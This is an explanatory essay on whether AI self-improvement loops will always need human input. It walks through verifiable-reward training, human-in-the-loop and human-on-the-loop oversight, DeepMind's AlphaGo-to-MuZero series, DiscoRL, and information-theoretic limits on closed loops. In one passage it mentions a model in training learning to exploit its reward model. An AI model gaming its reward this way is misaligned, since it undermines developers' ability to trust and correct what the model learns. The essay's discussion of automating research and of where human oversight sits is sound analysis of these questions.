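# Whether AI improvement loops will always need human input

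## What people supply to an AI improvement loop, and what "necessary" could mean

An AI improvement loop is a repeated process in which people or programs check a system's outputs, select some of them, and use those to improve the system or its successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, long before there was a working example. He argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Engineers now routinely build parts of such a loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that revise their own answers, train on text they generated, rewrite the software around them or carry out AI research.

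People still supply much of the input to AI improvement loops, including the problems, the checks on answers and the decisions about what to keep. Researchers disagree about whether that will last. Some think the help is temporary, and they usually cite the game-playing programs from AlphaGo to MuZero, which needed less and less of it. Others think problems, checks and selection must always come from outside the loop. The two sides often have different inputs, different loops and different senses of "must" in mind.

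### One turn of a simple loop

Developers usually start by pre-training a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of human writing. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that over the past year the stages after general pre-training have begun to use more computing power than pre-training itself.

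When a program can check answers, it can also compute the reward. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes it as the dominant method for mathematical reasoning.

Suppose the problem is to add up the first 40 odd numbers. The answer, 1,600, sits in the training set next to the question. The model writes eight solutions, each ending in a number. A verifier, meaning whatever judges whether an output is correct or good, compares each number with 1,600, finds two matches, and gives those a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. Selection comes next: the decision about what to keep and build on. In GRPO, a common algorithm that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, selection is a matter of weighting. The algorithm compares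 each reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the reasoning in the two correct solutions more probable and the reasoning in the six wrong ones less probable, and training moves on to the next problem.

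Under this formula, if all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful for training as the model gets better at solving them, and somebody or something has to supply harder ones.

No person graded the eight solutions, which is the main attraction of the method. But the question and the 1,600 had to be supplied, and programmers wrote the checker. Checkers also need upkeep. *Where the Verifier Fails* documents one whose tolerance for error grew with the size of the number, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards.

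### The research around the loop

That training process is an inner loop. The outer loop is the research that designs, runs and replaces training processes. Somebody chose the algorithm, decided that mathematics was worth training on, read the test results and judged whether the new model should replace the old one. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists the jobs in this outer loop: data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who scale up small experiments, people who find or generate training data, and safety teams who check the result. These jobs will not all be automated at the same speed. A coder may soon do the whole job without typing code, while people could be needed for longer to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

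Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own outer loop has changed. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents. Chatbots then contributed snippets, coding agents later wrote whole files, and current agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?".

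An inner loop can run for weeks without human intervention while people make every decision in the outer loop, so a claim that a system improves itself autonomously means little unless we know which part runs without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who describes recursive improvement should specify how much human involvement there is and where. Chen and colleagues use three grades of involvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the improvement signal is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. Nearly all the work in their survey has a human on the loop, though they warn that outsiders can see the most advanced practice inside companies only through what those companies publish.

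### Inputs people supply once, and inputs they must keep supplying

Human input means anything people supply to a loop. A one-off input is one that people supply once and the loop reuses. A recurring input is one that people must supply again for each further gain.

| Human input | Examples | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The rules of chess; the logic of a proof language | One-off |
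| Demonstrations | Text for pre-training; expert answers to imitate | One-off for a given collection; recurring if stronger models need fresh material |
| Problems | Exam questions with answers; software bugs to fix | Recurring, unless a program can generate them |
| Verifiers | A test suite; a doctor who grades medical answers | One-off for a program, apart from repairs; recurring for a person |
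| Selection | Which attempts to train on; which model to release | One-off where a fixed rule decides; recurring where people decide case by case |
| Goals | "Prove these theorems"; what a chatbot should refuse | One-off while the task stays the same; recurring when it changes |
| Research decisions | Which experiment to run next; when to drop a method | Recurring |

Several rows have two answers because people can often turn a recurring input into a one-off input by writing it down. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now poses medical questions to AI models and corrects misleading or unsafe answers. She works through Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI developers. Its experts grade answers against a rubric that they have drawn up with others in their field, and one rubric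 can serve for many answers. The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings, to do the grading. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, explains that storing human preferences in a reward model makes the loop self-contained, but that the model in training can learn to exploit the reward model, which is also weak on cases unlike those it was trained on. When that happens, people have to rate answers again.

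The market for this work is large and growing. Gold cites a PitchBook analyst who valued the industry at $17 billion or more. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information took from a financial document: Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Developers would hardly pay that much for something they could reuse indefinitely, so this is decent evidence that current methods need recurring input, but much weaker evidence about future methods. The models improved over the same year, so spending per unit of improvement may have risen or fallen. Mercor has also bought a start-up that designs simulated software environments, which some researchers expect to replace human feedback in part of this work.

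### Outside the loop, but not human

An outside signal is information that the system did not produce itself. People are only one source of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists checks that need no person when they are used: proof checkers for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for facts, and the win or loss at the end of a game. Laboratory experiments are another such check. People wrote the compiler and built the laboratory, but those are one-off inputs, and no person decides whether the code compiles or how the chemicals react.

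Many arguments for permanent human involvement show that a loop needs something from outside and conclude that it needs people, which does not follow. Schaul's analysis is a good test of this inference because it starts from the hardest case, a closed system, which receives no outside signal after it starts except any fixed feedback rule built into it. He argues that such a system can master a capability if it has informative feedback that matches what an outside observer wants, broad enough experience, and enough computing capacity. None of these conditions explicitly requires a person. But the observer's purpose still has to get into the feedback, and Schaul notes that this puts a heavy burden on whoever sets the system up. In his account, people provide a large input once, at the start.

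So far, non-human checks work only for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human ratings, because these rewards apply only where a program can verify the output objectively, and even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Lawyers, for example, still judge whether a legal brief is persuasive.

### What counts as the "self"

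Definitions of self-improvement differ mainly in how much human input they permit, so some disagreements about whether people are necessary are really about what "self-improvement" means. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, observes that people apply "recursive self-improvement" even to AI that only makes human researchers more productive.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and then use the revised version. People can do most of the work under that definition. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. The loop must run without continuous human supervision, but it can use external components such as teacher models, verifiers and reward models, as long as the process is automatic once it starts. They envision people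 only starting the system. In the terms used above, their definition allows one-off human input and rules out recurring input.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sets a different requirement, that a change the system keeps must also alter how the next improvement comes about. Systems with fixed rules for proposing and judging changes count only as precursors. This requirement goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", which, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), meant growth in the capacity to improve and not just in performance. Anthropic's definition is the strictest about human involvement, since it requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement in that sense needs no human direction by definition, while under the loose definition it is already happening, with people involved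 throughout.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. Genewein and colleagues treat the word as purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. That definition leaves open where the boundary of the "self" lies, which is Salvaggio's concern. Something has to generate the signal that drives improvement, and something has to change that signal, or the loop becomes like a microphone next to its own speaker. Whether the components that do this belong to the "self" can be arbitrary. Yang and colleagues would class a proof checker as an external component. Schaul imagines a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he puts the proof checker inside it, along with a collection of theorems and a reward of +1 for each newly verified proof. The parts are the same in both descriptions,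 so it is more useful to ask who, if anyone, has to do more work before the next gain.

### Three claims about necessity

"AI improvement needs people" can mean that human input is necessary in principle, so that no possible loop could keep improving without it. If one-off input counts, this is true but uninteresting, because people built the computers. The claim is worth arguing about if it means recurring input, and a single loop that kept improving without recurring input would refute it.

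"Necessary" can also mean that the loop needs human input with present methods. Experiments and laboratory records bear on this claim, and its truth can change from one year to the next. Or it can mean that people should choose to keep supplying input, whether or not the loop would run without them. Benchmark results can't refute this claim because it is about what people ought to do.

The obstacles that Genewein and colleagues list on the way to superhuman AI fall under different claims. The "evaluation problem" is a limit of present methods, since nobody yet knows how to produce feedback that scales quickly and still works beyond human ability. "Deliberate slowdown" is a choice. The "abstraction barrier" comes closest to a claim in principle, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. If true, it would make contact with the physical world necessary,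 but that outside signal need not come from humans.

Someone can reject the claim in principle and still hold the claim about choice. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to better versions of itself, as iron tools were in making iron. In strong recursion, it plans and builds its successor autonomously. Ball looks at evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on "well-specified tasks" and suspects that human researchers, working towards objectives that managers set, very often do the specifying. That judgement is about present methods, but he also thinks people should keep practical control of AI development however useful automation becomes, and would want this even if the specifying were automatic.

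In practice, it is hard to tell whether an improvement loop needs human input or whether a rule requires it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems*, one future Anthropic describes is that AI automates more and more research while people remain responsible for strategic direction. People might keep that role because the systems are bad at it, or because the company's rules reserve it for people. A record of a person approving an experiment would look the same in either case. To find out whether the loop needed the approval, someone would have to remove it and see whether the improvement continued.

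Let $h$ be the hours of human input that a loop needs per unit of progress, say per fixed step on some measure of capability. On the temporary view, $h$ can fall towards zero, while on the structural view it has a floor, $h_{\min} > 0$. Both views allow $h$ to fall, so a drop from 100 hours to 10 doesn't show whether there is a floor at, say, 5. Total human hours can also rise while $h$ falls, if progress speeds up enough. And $h$ could fall because people have less to offer. Yang and colleagues point out that once a model matches its supervisors, their feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it.

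Even a low floor limits progress. Let $B$ be the human research bandwidth, the hours of skilled attention available each week to direct, judge and approve research. Progress per week then cannot exceed $B / h_{\min}$. With 1,000 hours a week and a floor of 10 hours per unit, the ceiling is 100 units a week, and adding computers does not raise it. With no floor, human time would not impose this ceiling. That would remove one obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in labour, computing or other inputs from outside the loop.

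## What AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero each stopped needing

The best-known evidence that an improvement loop can work with less human input comes from four game-playing programs that the AI laboratory DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019. Each did without something that people had supplied to its predecessor, and none played worse overall. All four played Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and try to surround the most territory. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that Go was hard to program because no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked. The knowledge of how to play well therefore had to come from machine learning.

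### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

AlphaGo used two neural networks. Its policy network gave each possible move a probability, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position.

The designers first trained the policy network to imitate people. It learned to predict the moves that human players had made in 30 million positions, taken from about 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, where strong players compete online. It got 57% right on positions outside its training set, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The designers also gave it 48 layers of information about each position, including facts a Go player would look for, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones.

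In the next stage, self-play, the network played earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely. This stage ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, according to a post that quotes the original AlphaGo paper in a Go forum thread, *Paper discussion*. The new network beat the imitation network 80% of the time. The designers then generated 30 million more games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner.

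In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Lee was trained over several months.

### How search gives the network something better to copy

A network that trained only on its own favourite moves would have no reason to improve. The later programs solved this with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo had used mainly to choose moves in matches. The search runs many simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate of who is winning there, and passes the estimate back up the line. At every step it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

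$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves, $Q(a)$ is the average estimate from those that tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The search begins with moves that have a high probability and shifts towards moves with high average estimates.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, the positions that follow A average 0.1 and those that follow B average 0.3. With $c = 1$, the formula sends about 155 of 1,600 simulations through A and 1,445 through B. The network is then trained to match these shares, roughly 10% and 90%, which moves its probability for B from 0.2 towards 0.9. The next search starts from better probabilities and so produces better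 targets again.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured the finished network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. The extra strength came from computing time and from the rules of Go, which determine exactly what position follows each move and who has won at the end.

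### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor, used one network for both jobs and trained it from scratch:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play.
2. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move.
3. The rules decide who won. For every position the program stores the search's move probabilities $\pi$ and the winner $z$.
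4. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities $p$ and its predicted winner $v$ to reduce the error

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

5. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The terms of the loss penalise, in order, wrong predictions of the winner, move probabilities that differ from the search's, and large weights $\theta$. The last penalty helps prevent overfitting. Selection happens in step 5, under a fixed rule that no person has to apply.

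AlphaGo Zero trained for three days without human intervention and produced 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after three days. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

Two further comparisons help show how much the human games had contributed. In the first, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate the KGS players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The margin is hard to interpret without knowing whether both had equal training, but human games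 were clearly unnecessary for reaching that level.

### AlphaZero: one set of settings for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a Go position means, so the designers turned each training position into eight. They had also tuned the search settings for Go with an automatic optimiser.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped both. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack Go's symmetries, so AlphaZero did not use them in any game. It ran with the same settings in all three, except that the amount of random exploration depended on how many legal moves a game usually offers. The designers also removed the 55% test and simply kept training the latest network. They trained a separate copy for each game and reported these results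 from 100-game matches:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs full of expert knowledge. Stockfish, for instance, had a carefully tuned book of openings and hand-made measures of pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero had none of this, and it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

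AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network. Its designers still gave it the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, inputs that tracked repeated positions and castling rights, and a limit on game length.

### MuZero: a learned model inside the search

AlphaZero's search uses a simulator to apply the rules and compute the position after each move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator inside the search with a neural network, because robots and industrial plants don't come with perfect simulators.

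MuZero has three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the boards or screens seen so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $s^0$. Given a hidden state and a possible move $a^k$, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. Then $f$ predicts good moves and the eventual outcome, as AlphaZero's network does. The search can therefore look ahead using only $g$ and $f$. In training, the program takes a stretch of a real game and applies $g$ for five moves. It compares the predicted rewards and outcomes with what happened, and the predicted move probabilities with what the search recommended. The hidden state doesn't have to look like a board, so long as the predictions are right.

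The paper's abstract claims superhuman play "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of the search but not of the whole training process. Inside the search, MuZero had to learn which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when a game is over. Outside it, an ordinary program that knew the rules ran every game. That program supplied:

- the current board or screen, and the new one after each real move;
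- the legal moves in the actual position, which is the root of the search tree;
- the end of the game, and the result or the points scored.

Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero needs no list of legal moves deeper in the search tree because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. But illegal moves never occurred in those games because the list of legal moves at the root, the current position, excluded them. The designers also used their knowledge that draws in chess can depend on repetition or on a long stretch without progress. AlphaZero's network received the last eight positions, and they extended this to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws.

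With those inputs, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program, R2D2. On this scale, random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

Search helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Go play kept getting stronger as it searched up to a hundred times longer than it had in training, but its Atari scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations. The designers suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. In any loop that learns from its own search, a poor model can produce poor training targets.

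### What people supplied to each program

| System | Human games | Hand-made features | Rules in the search | Reward | Architecture | Search method | Tuning | Choice of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions | Many, chosen by Go experts and programmers | Given | Win or loss | Designed: separate policy and value networks | Designed: tree search plus fast play-outs | By designers | Go |
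| AlphaGo Zero | None | Board grid and symmetries | Given | Win or loss | Designed: one network | Designed: tree search alone | Search settings tuned automatically for Go | Go |
| AlphaZero | None | Board grid and rule counters | Given | Win, draw or loss | Designed: same for all games | Designed: tree search | Settings shared across games | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | None | Board or screen history, coded moves | Learned, except legal moves at the root | Result or points | Designed: three functions | Designed: tree search over a learned model | Mostly earlier programs' settings | The same three, plus 57 Atari games |

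The left half of the table changes a good deal from row to row. In every row of the right half, people made the main decisions and a program that ran the game supplied the reward.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule that people did not write

All four programs learned using update rules devised by people. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) noted that researchers had found such rules by hand over many years, and examined whether a program could discover them from data. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025), a *Nature* paper on a system called DiscoRL, reported that a program had found a rule that beat the ones people had designed.

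DiscoRL uses two learning processes, one inside the other. In the inner process, a population of game-playing programs learns in many environments, all with the same update rule. The outer process uses their combined experience to improve the rule, and the programs go on learning with the new version. The rule governs both how the programs choose moves and what they learn to predict, but people did not specify what the predictions should mean. The researchers found that the predictions reflected upcoming large rewards and how undecided the program would be about its next moves.

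*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a rule called Disco57 averaged 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, counting only the middle half of the scores, and outperformed earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Disco103, which was discovered using a more varied set of environments, performed even better.

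DiscoRL automated part of the outer loop of research, which none of the four earlier programs did. People still chose the environments, decided to maximise the score, designed the networks, and wrote the process that searches for rules. Disco103's success also suggests that better rules depend on more varied environments. If people have to build those environments, the method has replaced one kind of human input with more of another, unless [a system can set its own tasks](#).

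### The case for extrapolating

David Silver, who co-wrote the papers on these systems, has long argued that human knowledge is a limitation as well as a help. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable, and described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". The AlphaGo Zero results support the view that human knowledge can be a limitation, since the network that imitated people ended up weaker than the one that didn't.

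Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods able to use more computing power later overtake these systems. Chess and Go are two of his examples, and he names search and learning as the methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. If he is right, reliance on human input should decline as more computing becomes available.

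Silver and Sutton applied this to current AI in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that systems which learn from human data will run short of useful data, and that future systems should learn mainly from acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as a person's heart rate or exam results. Their proposal would remove most human demonstrations and judgements, but people would still influence the goals, because Silver and Sutton expect users to guide which measurements count.

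### Marcus's objection, and what MuZero did to it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that DeepMind had overstated how much it had removed. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats a system's abilities as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it tree search, a network structure that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board, the rules, and the symmetries of Go. Most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors knew Go well, including the professional player Fan Hui.

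Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no built-in rules, game-specific representations or tree search. He suspected that the Atari program would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because it had more built-in structure, and the history looks less like a steady removal of human input.

He also objected that researchers who keep removing things from a system that plays Go may find the minimum that Go requires, but can't conclude that the same minimum is enough for everything. He thought the results supported a claim about two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and that the claim perhaps didn't extend even to other kinds of games.

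MuZero came out the following year. Marcus had complained that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game, and MuZero learned a usable substitute for them. He had also predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than a program for just one of them. MuZero did need an extra function, $g$, and a way to handle points scored during play, but it needed less built-in knowledge. His prediction was therefore right about machinery, but wrong if he also meant knowledge. Every version used tree search, as he would have expected.

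Sutton and Marcus disagree less about the facts than it seems. Marcus sees tree search as human knowledge that programmers built in, while Sutton sees it as the kind of general method that people ought to build in, because it improves with computing power. Both descriptions fit, and under either one tree search was a one-time input, since nobody had to reinvent it for chess or shogi.

### Did the inputs disappear or move?

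AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. It generated its own games using the rules of Go and computing power, so no one at DeepMind had to do extra work for each human game it replaced. In its three-day run, it played about 30 games against itself for every human game in AlphaGo's training set. AlphaZero also stopped using the symmetries of Go, and its large supply of self-play games made up for them.

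AlphaZero and MuZero still depended on tuning, but most of it had been done for earlier systems. AlphaZero needed almost no adjustment for chess because it reused settings that an optimiser had already found for AlphaGo Zero. MuZero's designers started from AlphaZero's network and search settings. This tuning is also a one-off input, so each new game needs little more of it, though finding the settings still took work.

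Some of the credit for AlphaGo Zero's strength also belongs to its designers. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on identical data to measure how much the architecture contributed. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. For comparison, the finished AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. These two human design decisions clearly contributed a lot, although the figures come from different experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

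MuZero's search no longer used the rules of the game, but the program that ran the games still did. Removing the rules from the search is a real gain for tasks where the physical world can take the place of that program, because nobody has to write down the laws that govern it. The gain is smaller in chess, where someone had written the program anyway.

DeepMind's researchers did not try to remove the reward or the choice of game in any of the four systems, so the trend across them is no evidence about whether that is possible. The researchers also chose what to remove at each step, and may well have started with what was easiest to replace.

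Each program in the series improved itself within its own training run, but none designed its successor. People read the AlphaGo Zero results, saw that the method might work in chess, and built AlphaZero. Within a training run, the inner loop, human hours per unit of progress fell almost to zero. The series gives no sign of a similar fall in the outer loop, where researchers produced every step from one program to the next. DiscoRL is the exception, but it automated only one of the many decisions involved.

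### How much a board game resembles research

In Go, the score is exact and takes almost no computation. AlphaZero played about 1,360 games a second in its chess run, and each ended with a correct result. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right automatically, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player.

AI research provides much less feedback of this kind than games do. If each experiment took one hour on one machine, 1,000 machines would need about five years to run 44 million experiments, the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training. The results would be noisy, and no rule settles some of the most important questions, such as whether a finding is interesting. [Checking answers outside games](#) is a separate problem.

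Even video games can be difficult when the score gives little guidance. MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of correct actions before earning any points. The human tester scored 4,753. On Pitfall, MuZero also scored 0, while the human tester scored 6,464. These results show that human examples were easiest to remove where rewards were frequent or where search could make up for rare ones. They date from 2019 and don't show that later systems would also fail at such games.

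An AI that does research need not begin from random play, because pre-training gives language models a head start and should let them learn from far fewer attempts. But pre-training relies on human data, which AlphaGo Zero had stopped needing. Language models that are pre-trained and then improved with reinforcement learning follow the same order as the original AlphaGo, which learned to copy human moves before it played against itself.

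## Whether a closed loop can produce anything new

AlphaZero was a closed system, with the rules of the game as its only feedback, and it still learned to beat champion programs. Yet a common argument from information theory seems to rule this out:

1. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
2. A closed loop only processes what it already has.
3. So a closed loop cannot improve.

If this argument were right, every improvement loop would need continual input from a person or some other outside source. The argument fails for Go, but a narrower version of it is still defensible.

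### The data processing inequality

The claim about processing is a theorem. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about some quantity $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Y$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the mutual information between them as the difference:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

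Now suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, so whoever produces $Z$ can look at $Y$ but not at $X$. Mathematicians write this as $X \to Y \to Z$ and call it a Markov chain. The data processing inequality is then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Suppose the odds are even that it rained in a village on some day long ago, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. A diary that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits of information about the rain. If a clerk copies the diary and makes a mistake 10% of the time, the copy is right 82% of the time and gives only 0.32 bits. A more careful clerk could keep all 0.53 bits but could never add to them, because the clerk didn't see the weather.

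Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output. Let $X$ be the truth about a task, $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds, and $D_t$ the data it generates. If nothing else enters, the chain is $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$, and therefore

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers have no connection with $X$. They make the model's outputs more varied but don't help it tell good ones from bad. Li and colleagues expect each round to lose a little information about $X$ in practice, because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

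They saw something like this in their own work. They trained a model to judge whether chatbot replies met the user's requirements, which it had to guess from the conversation. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements while keeping the replies the same. The judge accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them. The inequality allows for this, but it would equally have allowed for a judge that drifted towards accepting everything.

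### Why the argument fails for Go

The rules of Go determine the best moves in every position, and a computer with unlimited time could find them by working backwards from every possible ending. If $X$ is the set of best moves, then $H(X \mid \text{rules}) = 0$, and anyone who has the rules already has all the Shannon information about $X$. AlphaZero's loop had the rules from the start, so the inequality allowed it to improve all the way to perfect play.

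The same is true in arithmetic. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in Shannon's sense a person who knows the number has complete information about them. That person still has to work to find 89 and 97. Shannon's measure doesn't include this work, and AlphaZero's training consisted of work of this kind.

The argument therefore goes wrong when it infers "no improvement" from "no new information". *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, holds that no amount of processing can replace having enough relevant data, but that processing can make calculations feasible. A game-playing AI improves in the second way, through processing.

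Critics of self-improving language models can accept this. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) treats the inequality as a ceiling but accepts that different methods can reach different parts of the information below it. The paper objects to loops in which a new model learns only to reproduce the old model's output. Perfect training then gives back the old model, and imperfect training gives a different model, but nothing makes it better. The loop needs a criterion for "better" beyond agreement with itself, such as the game rules that determined whether AlphaZero won.

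### Epiplexity: information for an observer with limited computing power

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what Shannon's theory leaves out. One puzzle it considers is AlphaZero, where the algorithm and the rules of chess are both short, yet training produces megabytes of weights that contain openings, tactics and strategy. Under standard information theory, almost none of this is new information.

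They define information relative to an observer who can run programs only for a limited time $T$. The observer wants to describe some data $X$ in as few bits as possible, using a program $P$ that assigns a probability to each possible dataset, followed by a code for the actual data. The code is shorter when the program gave the data a higher probability. The best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

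where $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that run within the time limit and $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The two parts of the total are

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can learn from the data. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A long series of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("each side, half the time") captures everything anyone could learn about it.

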